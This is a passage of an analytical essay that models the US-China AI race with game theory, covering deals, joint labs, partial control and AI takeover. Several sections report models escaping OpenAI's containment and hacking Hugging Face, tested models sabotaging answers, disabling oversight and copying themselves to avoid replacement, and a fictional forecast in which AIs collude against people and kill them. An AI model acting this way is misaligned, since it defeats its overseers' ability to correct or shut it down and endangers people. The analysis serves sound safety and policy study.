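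A deal that both sides prefer today can become a bad one for whichever side pulls ahead. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and uses it to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before its own chances of winning fall. Suppose the two states are dividing resources worth 1 this year and 10 over the whole future. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war now but only a 10% chance next year, and war would cost it 2.

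Fighting now is therefore worth 3 to the declining state. The rising state could offer it everything this year, but that is worth only 1. Next year the rising state would have no reason to offer anything, because its rival would no longer gain by fighting. So the declining state attacks, although both states would have preferred a lasting even split. It attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear an invasion.

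The AI example has the same weakness. An even split with a 10% takeover risk is worth 0.45 to each side. Once a side's chance of being first rises above about 55%, it does better by breaking the deal and racing. If value grows with the square root of a side's share and second place is worth nothing, the deal survives until one side's chance exceeds 91%. Diminishing returns help a deal survive ordinary changes in the lead, but not a breakthrough that makes one side almost certain to win.

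Powell finds that war results from large, rapid shifts in power. The sides might manage a slow shift by adjusting the terms of their agreement, but they would have little time to do so if AI began improving itself quickly. Some concessions also shift power themselves. In Powell's example, giving up the Golan Heights would also have meant giving up a military advantage in later disputes. Handing over advanced chips could have the same effect.

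A state that expects to lose its bargaining power might attack its rival's data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt this. For example, leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and according to the paper, an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

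### Making promises believable

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. In effect, they ask how a likely winner can make second place more valuable before anyone has won. They identify two difficulties. Penalties large enough to deter a country today may mean little to it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. Its intentions may also change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing ones.

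Gestures that require real sacrifice don't solve this, because an aggressive government would willingly make them too. It has even more to gain from avoiding an attack until it is strong enough to dominate. Economic sanctions might not worry a country about to become dominant. *Against racing to AGI* suggests them as a starting point but acknowledges that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement.

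Verification would help if inspectors could catch a cheat in time. Suppose a secret sprint would give one side a 95% chance of being first, and discovery would return both sides to an even race. With the earlier numbers, an undetected sprint is worth 0.67, the deal 0.45 and the open race 0.42. Inspectors would need at least an 88% chance of catching the cheat to deter a sprint, because the open race is only slightly worse for the cheat than the deal. If a takeover were worth −1 instead of 0, a 9% chance would be enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that agreements based on verification alone could become unstable, and notes that some kinds of agreement would reduce the chance of catastrophe more than others. The agreements that reduce it more would also give a cheat more to lose.

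According to Patell and Guest, inspectors would have to establish that a country's known AI systems can't or won't help it dominate others, and that it has no secret systems that would. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the country.

Another option is to hand over something valuable as a deposit. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. In the example above, deterring a side with a 95% chance of winning would require a deposit worth about 0.22, over a fifth of everything at stake. No government could deposit that much before AI had created most of the wealth at stake. A country strong enough to dominate its rival might also be able to take its chips back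 from the host.

Forethought's essay on early deals proposes that rivals grow in step, each retaliating as soon as the other exceeds its agreed share of power. Like the trigger strategy in the RAND model, this depends on spotting a breach early. It also requires that no single breach be decisive. The rivals might agree to stay vulnerable to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences.

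AI could make such promises more binding. Each side could give an AI system the authority to punish breaches, even when a human leader would no longer see any point in doing so. The two countries could also build a joint military force, run by AI systems they had designed together to enforce the treaty. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these methods would work, but doubts that leaders would trust anything so strange.

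Using AI to enforce the deal could also raise the takeover risk that the deal was meant to reduce. Patell and Guest point out that developers can't yet make AI systems reliably refuse forbidden requests. A system built to resist changes to its principles would also be harder to correct if those principles were wrong. In the first example, the bargaining range disappears once the risk under the agreement exceeds 16%. Bargains with AI systems themselves raise a similar question of who would enforce them.

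*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that no realistic commitment between states can change their payoffs when survival is at stake. Patell and Guest respond to this kind of worry by suggesting that complete reassurance may be unnecessary. China might doubt that AI can deliver dominance, that America will get it first, or that America would use it to destroy other states. If these doubts already make an attack unattractive, a modest promise might be enough to keep the peace, and it might need to last only until China caught up.

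### Joint projects and shared benefits

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging two leading labs, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one called OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investments into it. The lab would develop one base model and adapt it separately for each country, and each country would get about half of the computing power for running models.

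Goldstein and Salib prefer a joint lab to a promise to exchange models, since either country could hand over an inferior model and secretly keep a better one. If the joint lab were the best in the world, both countries would know they had the best AI. But they would still have to be sure that neither had a better lab elsewhere, and researchers could take what they learned back to a secret national project. Persuading the United States to accept an equal split would also be hard, given its large lead in computing power. With the earlier numbers, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would refuse any share below 65%.

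Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a mostly democratic coalition that reflects American strength more closely. Its model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and a majority of the votes, and eight other founding countries would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, including outsiders that agreed to stop training frontier models. Countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

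America could decide most questions alone, but major ones, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. All the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted model, so that America couldn't simply take over once the project succeeded.

China would not be a founder, though it could join later. If it stayed outside in good standing, it would get about 1% of the equity, based on its population. In the first example, a rival with a one-in-five chance of winning needs 28%. With square-root values and second place worth nothing, such a rival would still need 2.4%, but in Forethought's example with 10,000 units, less than 0.1% would be enough. The offer also includes cheap access to AI, trade, and a commitment not to use AI to violate a country's sovereignty, which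 may matter more to China than the equity. If China refused, the project would be an American-led competitor in the same race. Forethought concedes that the project could lead to racing or conflict, that it might be slow and bureaucratic, and that its founders would not represent most of the world.

Intelsat's history suggests that such arrangements last only while their members need them. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001, after the end of the Cold War rivalry that had motivated the United States.

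Rivals can also share benefits without building anything together, as in the windfall clause. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that access to AI resources could persuade countries behind the frontier to join a treaty, and that members could restrict trade in AI products with countries that break its rules. These incentives are more likely to persuade countries with little chance of winning a race than to persuade China, which might gain more by continuing to race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would instead have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops dangerous AI development. The coalition would limit the scale of training and track AI chips, while leaving current AI in use. Neither country would have to trust the other with a share of superintelligence, but according to the paper,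 advances in AI could undermine the agreement.

American officials show little interest in a grand bargain. On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is expected to lead the American delegation to the AI talks with China, ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", the Center for American Progress reports. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warns against "unrealistic cooperation". It advises the government to keep American technology from helping China and to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first.

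Even if both governments wanted a deal, other people might have reason to object, since about four in five people live in neither country and would have no say in how the two divided power. Forethought argues that two centres of power would still be better than one, because people could compare them and the two could trade. It also warns that leaders might sign away things whose value they don't yet understand. For deals between individuals, it suggests capping the share of future resources that anyone can commit.

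In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) favours "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic but vital. Safety work in each country could make both better off without a division of power, though it would leave them less to gain from a deal. In the first example, if such work reduced the takeover risk under racing to below 25% but left the risk under an agreement at 10%, the bargaining range would disappear.

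## Winning the race without controlling the AI

The bargains in the previous section divide the power that advanced AI would give its builder. But the builder may get less power than either side expects. Its AI might follow most instructions and ignore the rest, or a few people inside the winning country might control the AI and stop answering to anyone else. In either case, a builder that raced for dominance would get only part of what it wanted, even without an AI takeover.

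### A smaller prize

The value of an actor's own victory, $w$, has been 1 in most of the examples so far. Partial control lowers it, and racing may lower it further by leaving the developer less time to learn how to direct its AI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability. Tests for dangerous behaviour also become less useful, since a racing developer can't easily stop when a model fails one.

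Let $w_R$ be the value of the actor's own victory after racing, and $w_H$ its value after holding back. Racing is then better when

$$(1-r_R)\big[(q_R-q_H)(w_H-l) - q_R(w_H-w_R)\big] > (r_R-r_H)(v_H-t).$$

The subtracted term is new. Racing gives the actor some extra victories but lowers the value of all its victories, including those it would have had without racing.

The table uses the probabilities from the first section, with a rival victory worth 0.3 and a takeover worth 0.

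| Own victory after racing | Own victory after holding back | Expected value of racing | Expected value of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.504 | 0.459 | race |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.462 | 0.432 | race |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.336 | 0.351 | hold back |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.336 | 0.432 | hold back |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.168 | 0.243 | hold back |

In the fourth row, the two terms in the square brackets are both 0.18, so they cancel and racing gains nothing. The extra takeover risk lowers the actor's expected payoff by 0.096. An actor that would get 0.9 from a careful victory should race only if a hasty victory would still be worth at least 0.83.

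One reply, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is that even a low chance of controlling the AI is better than the second mover's chance, which is zero. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly warns that companies that fall behind could be permanently displaced, and nations that do could become strategically vulnerable.

This reply works if second place is worth nothing. The fourth row would then give 0.252 for racing and 0.243 for holding back. But holding back becomes better once second place is worth more than about 0.03, compared with 0.43 under full control. An actor whose control would suffer this much from haste should race only if it thinks second place is almost worthless. Being strategically vulnerable in second place is bad, but a country in that position can still have a lot to lose.

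### The horse inside the gates

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, separates the fact that people are racing to build AI from the claim that racing is in their interest. Chess champions, for example, might play chess as hard as they can at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. People use the AI race to justify imposing large risks on others, and to dismiss coordination on the grounds that rivals will never stop. Both arguments require racing to be a good strategy, which the rivals' behaviour doesn't prove.

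Grace compares AI developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get one first. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. If they contain soldiers, the city that wins the race will be the first to fall.

In that case, $w$ is below $l$, and coming first is worse than coming second, as in the last row of the table. The first-mover gap is negative, so racing is a mistake even if it adds no takeover risk. If that risk is 0.1 either way, racing is worth 0.216 and holding back is worth 0.243.

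The comparison is weakest where it treats each city as separate. In a reply to *AI as a Trojan horse race* on the forum LessWrong, one reader suggests that all the competitors live inside the same walls and are pulling horses into different districts. In the models by Roussel and colleagues and by Tan, a catastrophe is also as bad for the loser as for the winner.

If slower development makes the AI safer, going slower can be worthwhile even when everyone shares the danger. In the first section's example, an actor that valued second place at 0.5 did better by holding back, although an AI takeover would have hurt both sides. Another reader concludes that a competitor's only rational strategies are to race as hard as it can or to stop the whole race. That would follow if speed had no effect on how safe the AI was.

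The rival might also have only partial control of its AI, which would lower $l$ as well as $w$. If any hasty winner gets 60% of the value of full control, the value of a rival victory falls from 0.3 to 0.18. If one's own careful victory is still worth 0.9, racing is worth 0.302 and holding back 0.356. Holding back is still better, but by a smaller margin. Racing would be better if careful developers had no better control than hasty ones, because every victory would then lose the same fraction of its value and the ranking would be the same as with full control.

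An uncontrolled AI would harm both sides, so coming first is worse than coming second only if the winner also suffers some harm that the loser avoids. For example, the winner's data centres might attract an attack, or its citizens might lose their democracy to whoever controls the AI.

### Three obstacles to a useful victory

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman discuss both of these harms in *The Manhattan Trap*. They start from two assumptions people make when arguing for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is self-defeating.

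Their first danger is war. A state that expects its rival's AI to defeat its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the AI is finished. The rival might not attack if it didn't understand what superintelligence could do, but then the leading state wouldn't need to race. The leading state could try to hide its project, but the energy use and construction would be hard to conceal. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

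A rival can keep up by using spies to steal the leader's research, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project. Better security makes this harder, but it also gives the rival more reason to attack.

The second danger is losing control. An AI that could defeat every army could also defeat the state that built it. The AI would probably have to improve very quickly to gain a decisive advantage before rivals caught up, and methods of controlling it might stop working before researchers could replace them. Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control is more likely if the assumption of a decisive advantage is true, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

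Even a state that avoided both dangers could lose its democracy. The company, official or agency that controlled the AI would have as large an advantage over the rest of the country as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also require speed and secrecy, leaving legislators and the public little chance to set limits. This danger lowers $w$ for ordinary citizens but not for the few people in control, who may also have the most influence over whether to race.

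The argument about war is the weakest. It treats a rival as either aware of superintelligence or unaware of it, but a government could take the idea seriously enough to fund its own project and still not risk nuclear retaliation to stop someone else's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports another doubt from Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, a rival has less reason to attack, but winning is also worth less, so his objection weakens the case for racing too.

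Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

But the other example requires much more trust. The United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling superintelligence if it builds it. If it doesn't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which the United States considers as bad as losing control. It should build, because building gives it a 90% chance of avoiding both outcomes, while holding back gives it only 80%. Two states in this position would both still prefer joint restraint, but each would have to be more than 90% confident that the other would hold back.

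The example leaves out two of the paper's three dangers. If an outcome where nobody builds superintelligence is worth 1, and the danger to democracy reduces the value of an American victory to 0.8, the required confidence that China is holding back falls from 90% to 72%. Adding a 10% chance of a ruinous war lowers it to 65%. If a Chinese victory were also worth 0.3, with the same 10% risk of losing control, the figure would be about 52%. The three dangers make restraint easier to justify, but with these numbers, the United States would still need good evidence that China was holding back.

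### What a lead is worth

Suppose the winner avoids all three dangers and has AGI a year before anyone else. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern asks what it would do next. Its success would prove that AGI was possible and reveal a lot about how to build it, so other countries would rush to copy the winner. The winner could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, seek international approval to bomb them, or license its AI to China. It could also do nothing, and have a year of economic growth above 10% before Chinese AGI arrived.

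Gwern doubts that a government would carry out any of the drastic options. After the Second World War, the mathematician John von Neumann favoured a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb. Gwern considers this a workable way to keep a nuclear monopoly, but there was never any chance that the United States would do it. Asking the AGI for a plan doesn't help if the government would refuse to carry out any plan that would work.

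The argument's weak point is the assumption that a country with AGI will see the same choices as it does now. Millions of AI researchers might find a way to protect the country without attacking anyone, or extend a one-year lead into a much longer one. Even so, someone who recommends racing should be able to say how likely these outcomes are.

The inequality gives a rough idea of how likely lasting dominance must be for racing to be better than holding back. Suppose the winner fully controls its AI, but if it fails to turn its lead into lasting dominance, the rival catches up and each gets 0.65, halfway between winning and losing. With the first section's probabilities, the chance of lasting dominance must be above 74%. At 50%, racing is worth 0.48 and holding back 0.52.

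Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to think the chance is lower than advocates of racing suppose. An advanced AI might overwhelm a country that has today's systems but not one that is only slightly behind. If progress at the frontier takes more and more resources, followers can catch up with fewer resources than the leader needs to pull away, partly by training their own models on the leader's outputs. They can also steal the leader's model. *Against racing to AGI* put the leading companies in 2025 at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would stop the best-resourced state attackers.

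An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, might still produce a decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make losing control of the AI more likely, and if that happened, no government would hold the advantage. This risk lowers the expected value of winning but doesn't eliminate it. They also acknowledge that none of their doubts is conclusive.

Their own payoffs also leave a state some reason to race. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 by racing alone, 3 from joint restraint, 2 if both race and 0 by holding back alone. The risks of racing then lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, and the doubts about dominance lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. A state that is certain of its rival's restraint now gets 3 either way. But if it has any doubt, racing is still better, because it gets 1 instead of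 0 if the rival races.

Restraint therefore has to make the rival more likely to hold back, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would. If a rival would hold back half the time when the other state races, restraint would have to raise that to more than two thirds. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

Advocates of racing also argue that the winner could use its lead to work on safety, as in Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposed six-month pause. In the fourth row of the table, racing becomes the better choice if such a pause raises the value of a hasty victory from 0.6 to more than 0.83, which means recovering over three quarters of the value lost to haste. The pause might also help by lowering the takeover risk. But a lead that a rival can erase by theft may not last six months, and a government that raced because it feared its rival may be reluctant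 to stop when it is ahead.

### An AI that absorbs power

Time would not be enough if people can't control superintelligence at all. In *Control Inversion*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that increasingly autonomous AI will absorb power instead of granting it, so whoever builds superintelligence first won't control it for long, if at all. He defines meaningful control as being able to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

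Aguirre gives three arguments. The first is that keeping control would be a contest against something faster and more capable than the people trying to restrain it. The second is that even a perfectly well-intentioned superintelligence would think too quickly and deeply for people to direct it. The third is that competition and the savings from delegating work would lead developers to give up control they might have kept.

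To illustrate the second argument, Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose company runs 50 times faster than the executive does. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Even employees who wish the executive well would find ways to work without waiting for approval. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, finds the comparison quite persuasive (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 435*).

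The executive in the comparison would lose control, but the company might still serve the executive's interests. Shareholders are slower and less informed than managers, yet they still receive dividends. A government that mainly wanted safety and prosperity could get most of what it wanted from an AI it couldn't supervise, as long as the AI shared its aims. A government that wanted to make the important decisions itself would value that outcome much less. The executive might also hire deputies who worked at the company's speed, but someone would then have to make sure the deputies were loyal.

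The argument also applies more strongly to some kinds of AI than to others. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) defines full AGI by its combination of intelligence, generality and autonomy. A system that lacks one of these might remain a tool. A country could therefore gain some power from narrow or closely supervised AI without building the kind that Aguirre expects to absorb that power.

If nobody could ever control superintelligence, developing it more slowly would achieve little, and the sensible choice would be not to build it. But Aguirre allows that a controlled version might be possible in theory, if developers expanded its abilities gradually and used mathematical proofs to verify its behaviour. To do this, they would have to reverse almost all their current priorities. If control is possible, a careful developer would have a much better chance of keeping it than a hasty one,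 and $w_H$ would be well above $w_R$.

### How well developers control their models now

No one can test control of superintelligence yet, but OpenAI has published evidence about controlling its strongest current models. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests in which the company reduced the models' safeguards to measure their hacking ability. The models got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

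The incident was a failure of containment, which is supposed to work even when a model misbehaves. The incident doesn't show how models behave with all their safeguards on. The damage reached both the developer and another company, which supports the view that competitors are exposed to the same risks.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards and letting them guide the pace of development. One was the Hugging Face incident, and the other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The planned improvements included more monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they act.

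A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would produce a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that is hard to anticipate. Developers are therefore training models before they can make such a case.

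By November, OpenAI had stronger containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes protections for research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The company can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, during which an AI working fifty times as fast as a person would do about half an hour's work. A more serious limitation is that someone has to notice the problem before giving the order.

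These measures mostly improve two of Aguirre's five kinds of control, the ability to set limits and the ability to shut a system down. They show less progress on understanding models or changing their goals. They also come from a single company, and other developers might have better or worse control.

The improvements had a drawback, since OpenAI says its September pause set it back against competitors. In the inequality, a company that pauses to work on safety accepts a lower chance of being first in order to raise the value of winning. A racing actor from the fourth row could give up five percentage points of that chance and still be better off if the value of its victory rose from 0.6 to more than about 0.63, even if the takeover risk stayed the same.

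## AI takeovers that leave people a share

If a developer completely loses control of its AI, the AI could kill everyone, but it could also leave people alive, or even leave them some of the world's resources. In most race models, these outcomes all have the same value, usually zero. To tell them apart, we have to treat AI systems as a third party in the race, with their own goals and something to bargain with.

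There is some evidence that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites two studies from around the start of 2025 in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models slipped mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight, or tried to copy themselves to other servers. Because these were staged tests, they provide little evidence about the goals a far more capable AI would have.

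### Why an AI might spare people

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to people would kill them. It could burn the biosphere for energy, or take the sun's output for itself and let the Earth freeze. Killing people would also stop them from building a second superintelligence that could compete with the first. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The remaining horses survive because some people like having them around.

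Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, replied in the comments that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow its expansion by about a month, and that killing everyone would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend much more than that on preserving nature or respecting gods they don't believe in. So even a very slight concern for people could be enough to save them.

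Soares mainly argues that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI that cared about something like humans might also prefer an improved imitation to real people. But he doesn't rule out a small future for people on a spare asteroid, or in a zoo run by aliens who had bought stored human brain states from the AI.

Christiano still thinks there is about a 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths, and he considers war between AI systems the most likely reason. Expanding a few days sooner would make little difference to AI systems as a group, but it could decide which of them gets most of the resources. If so, a close race between two countries is especially dangerous, because it could produce two evenly matched AIs, neither of which could slow down for people's sake without risking the loss of most of the resources to the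 other.

Ryan Greenblatt put numbers on these arguments in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks an AI that took over would be about 85% likely to have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. It might care about them a little, or expect others, such as aliens it met later, to reward it for sparing them. But he sees a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, was competing with other AIs, or never acted on such a minor goal.

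Greenblatt estimates a 15% chance that industrial expansion would kill everyone, after allowing for some chance that the AI cares more strongly about people. An AI might also kill people deliberately, or to make its takeover more likely to succeed. Overall, he estimates a 25% chance of extinction and expects about half of the people alive at the time to die.

One reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that the AI systems would care even slightly about people at no more than 10 to 15%. The reader argued that if developers were good enough at alignment to instil real concern for people, there probably wouldn't have been a takeover. This is a strong argument against counting on deliberate training, but a weaker one against Christiano's suggestion that AI systems could pick up minor preferences by accident, as people do. Nobody has data that could settle the question,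 so these estimates are best treated as guesses.

### How much people must keep for racing to pay

In the first section, a milder takeover strengthened the case for racing. Solving that section's inequality for $t$ gives the value of a takeover at which racing and holding back are equally good:

$$t^* = v_H - \frac{(1-r_R)(q_R-q_H)(w-l)}{r_R-r_H}.$$

An actor should race if it expects a takeover to leave it with more than $t^*$. In the first section's example, racing raised the chance of being first from 0.3 to 0.6 and the takeover risk from 0.1 to 0.3. If a rival victory is worth 0.5, then $v_H$ is 0.65 and the fraction is $0.105/0.2 = 0.525$. Therefore $t^*$ is $0.65 - 0.525 = 0.125$, or an eighth of the value of the actor's own victory.

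| Value of a rival victory ($l$) | Takeover value above which racing pays ($t^*$) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 |
| 0.3 | −0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 |

How large a residual share must be to be worth 0.125 depends on how an actor values resources. If value is proportional to resources, the actor must keep 12.5% of what it would have had by winning. If value is the square root of the share, 1.6% is enough. In Forethought's example, where the winner controls 10,000 units and every tenfold increase is equally valuable, about 3 units (0.03%) are enough. All three shares are far larger than a billionth, so an AI that spent only the minimum on keeping people alive would leave an actor that cares about resources with almost nothing.

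Someone who mainly cares about the people alive today might value the same outcome much more. Suppose half of them die, and the survivors' lives are half as good as they would have been after a victory. The takeover is then worth 0.25, which is above 0.125, so racing looks better.

But to be consistent, a person who counts survival as a large consolation after an AI takeover should also count it after a Chinese victory, since most people would presumably survive that too. If a Chinese victory is worth 0.9, then $t^*$ rises to 0.825 and holding back is clearly better.

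Greenblatt doubts that people should act very differently if they expect a takeover to kill 90% of people rather than 25%. That makes sense for someone who cares mostly about the long-run future, which a takeover would probably spoil in either case. But in a close decision, the difference could matter to a government that cares about its living citizens. If survivors' lives are half as good and a rival victory is worth 0.5, raising deaths from 25% to 90% lowers the value of a takeover from 0.375 to 0.05, and the better choice changes from racing to holding back.

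### When haste makes a takeover worse

The formula assumes that a takeover is equally bad whether or not the developer hurried. A hurried one might well be worse, partly because developers would have had less time to instil even a slight concern for people in their AIs. Greenblatt also expects more deaths if the AIs that take over are weaker, because they would find it harder to secure power without killing people. Racing could lead to a takeover by weaker AIs if developers gave AI systems power before they knew how to supervise them.

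Let $t_R$ be the value of a takeover after racing and $t_H$ its value after holding back. With a rival victory still worth 0.5, racing is better when

$$0.56 + 0.3t_R > 0.585 + 0.1t_H.$$

The first section's table favoured racing when a takeover left people something worth 0.3, but that result depends on how much they would keep after hurried development. If a takeover after careful development would leave them 0.3, one after hurried development must leave more than 0.183 for racing to be the better choice. If it leaves only 0.1, racing is worth 0.59 and holding back 0.615.

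A takeover could also be worse than extinction. Greenblatt mentions that an AI might threaten to harm people to extract something from another party that cared about them. Even a small chance of this can make racing the worse choice. If a takeover would usually be worth 0.3 but has a 5% chance of being worth −5, its expected value is 0.035, which is too low to justify racing. In this example, a chance of just over 3% is enough. If a takeover were certain to be worth −1, racing would be worth 0.26 and holding back 0.485.

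### Giving AI systems something to lose

In the scenarios so far, people who survive a takeover depend on the AI's goodwill. Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein ask whether people could make peace worthwhile for an AI without goodwill. They model people and AI systems as two players that can each attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by people include shutting down a misaligned AI or retraining it to have different goals, and an attack by the AI means permanently disabling people's ability to interfere. The table shows the payoff to people first and the AI's second.

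| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although each would have got 3,000 if they had kept the peace. Current law makes conflict more likely because it treats an AI as its owner's property. A company has good reason to replace an AI that only partly shares its goals, and the AI has good reason to resist. The company gets most of the benefit of shutting the system down, while everyone else shares the danger of retaliation.

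Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would work by itself. If people expect the AI to become stronger, they have a reason to attack while they still can, much as a declining state may attack a rising one. The AI would know this and wouldn't trust people to respect the right. A contract not to attack each other would have a similar problem, since the victim of a successful attack would have no court to turn to.

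One proposal is to give AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, as companies already can. An AI could then trade with people in small steps. For example, it might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. If either side cheated, a court could award damages. No single trade would be large enough to be worth a war, and an attack would end all future trade.

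To see how much trade is needed, suppose that future trade is worth $T$ to each side and that any attack destroys it. If the other side is peaceful, peace is now worth $3{,}000+T$ and attacking is worth 5,000. Peace becomes an equilibrium when $T$ exceeds 2,000. A side should then keep the peace if it thinks the probability that the other will too is above

$$\frac{1{,}000}{T-1{,}000}.$$

Each side needs to be more than 50% confident that the other will keep the peace when $T$ is 3,000, but just over 10% is enough when $T$ is 11,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains from trade to be enormous, in which case peace would need very little trust. They also suggest that cooperation could become the dominant strategy, but it doesn't in this version of the game, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. Legal rights turn the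 prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which people and AI systems could still fight because each fears that the other will attack.

The larger difficulty is that an AI may not need people for long. The proposal targets AI systems of moderate power, which might defeat people but can't be sure of it. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could continue even after AI systems were better than people at everything. Similarly, a lawyer who types faster than any assistant can still gain by hiring one, because the lawyer's time is worth more in court. But Soares argues that a sufficiently capable AI would have an option the lawyer lacks, and would take people apart and use the material to build better trading partners.

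The speed of the race therefore also affects this kind of peace. If trade is worth 1,000 a year to each side, it has to last more than two years for peace to be an equilibrium. An AI that expects to stop needing people within a year would do better by attacking, and people who foresaw this would do better by attacking first. A slower race could lengthen the period in which both sides gain from trade.

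Competition could also stop anyone from granting the rights. A company that let its AI keep part of what it earned would have less computing power for its own research than a company that kept everything, and might fall behind unless the law applied to all the leading developers.

### What happens when the AI systems make the deal

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional forecast in which the most important bargains are between AI systems. An American company, OpenBrain, is slightly ahead of a Chinese one, DeepCent, when OpenBrain finds signs that its best model is working against the company. The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down.

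In the race ending, OpenBrain's next model, Agent-5, is also misaligned. China, three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning. China's model, DeepCent-2, is misaligned too, and the two AIs agree to support each other against people. They propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. It is supposed to serve both countries but actually serves the two AIs. In 2030, when people are in the way of its expanding factories, it kills them with biological weapons. It stores scans of their brains, so people keep almost no share of the future unless those scans count as one.

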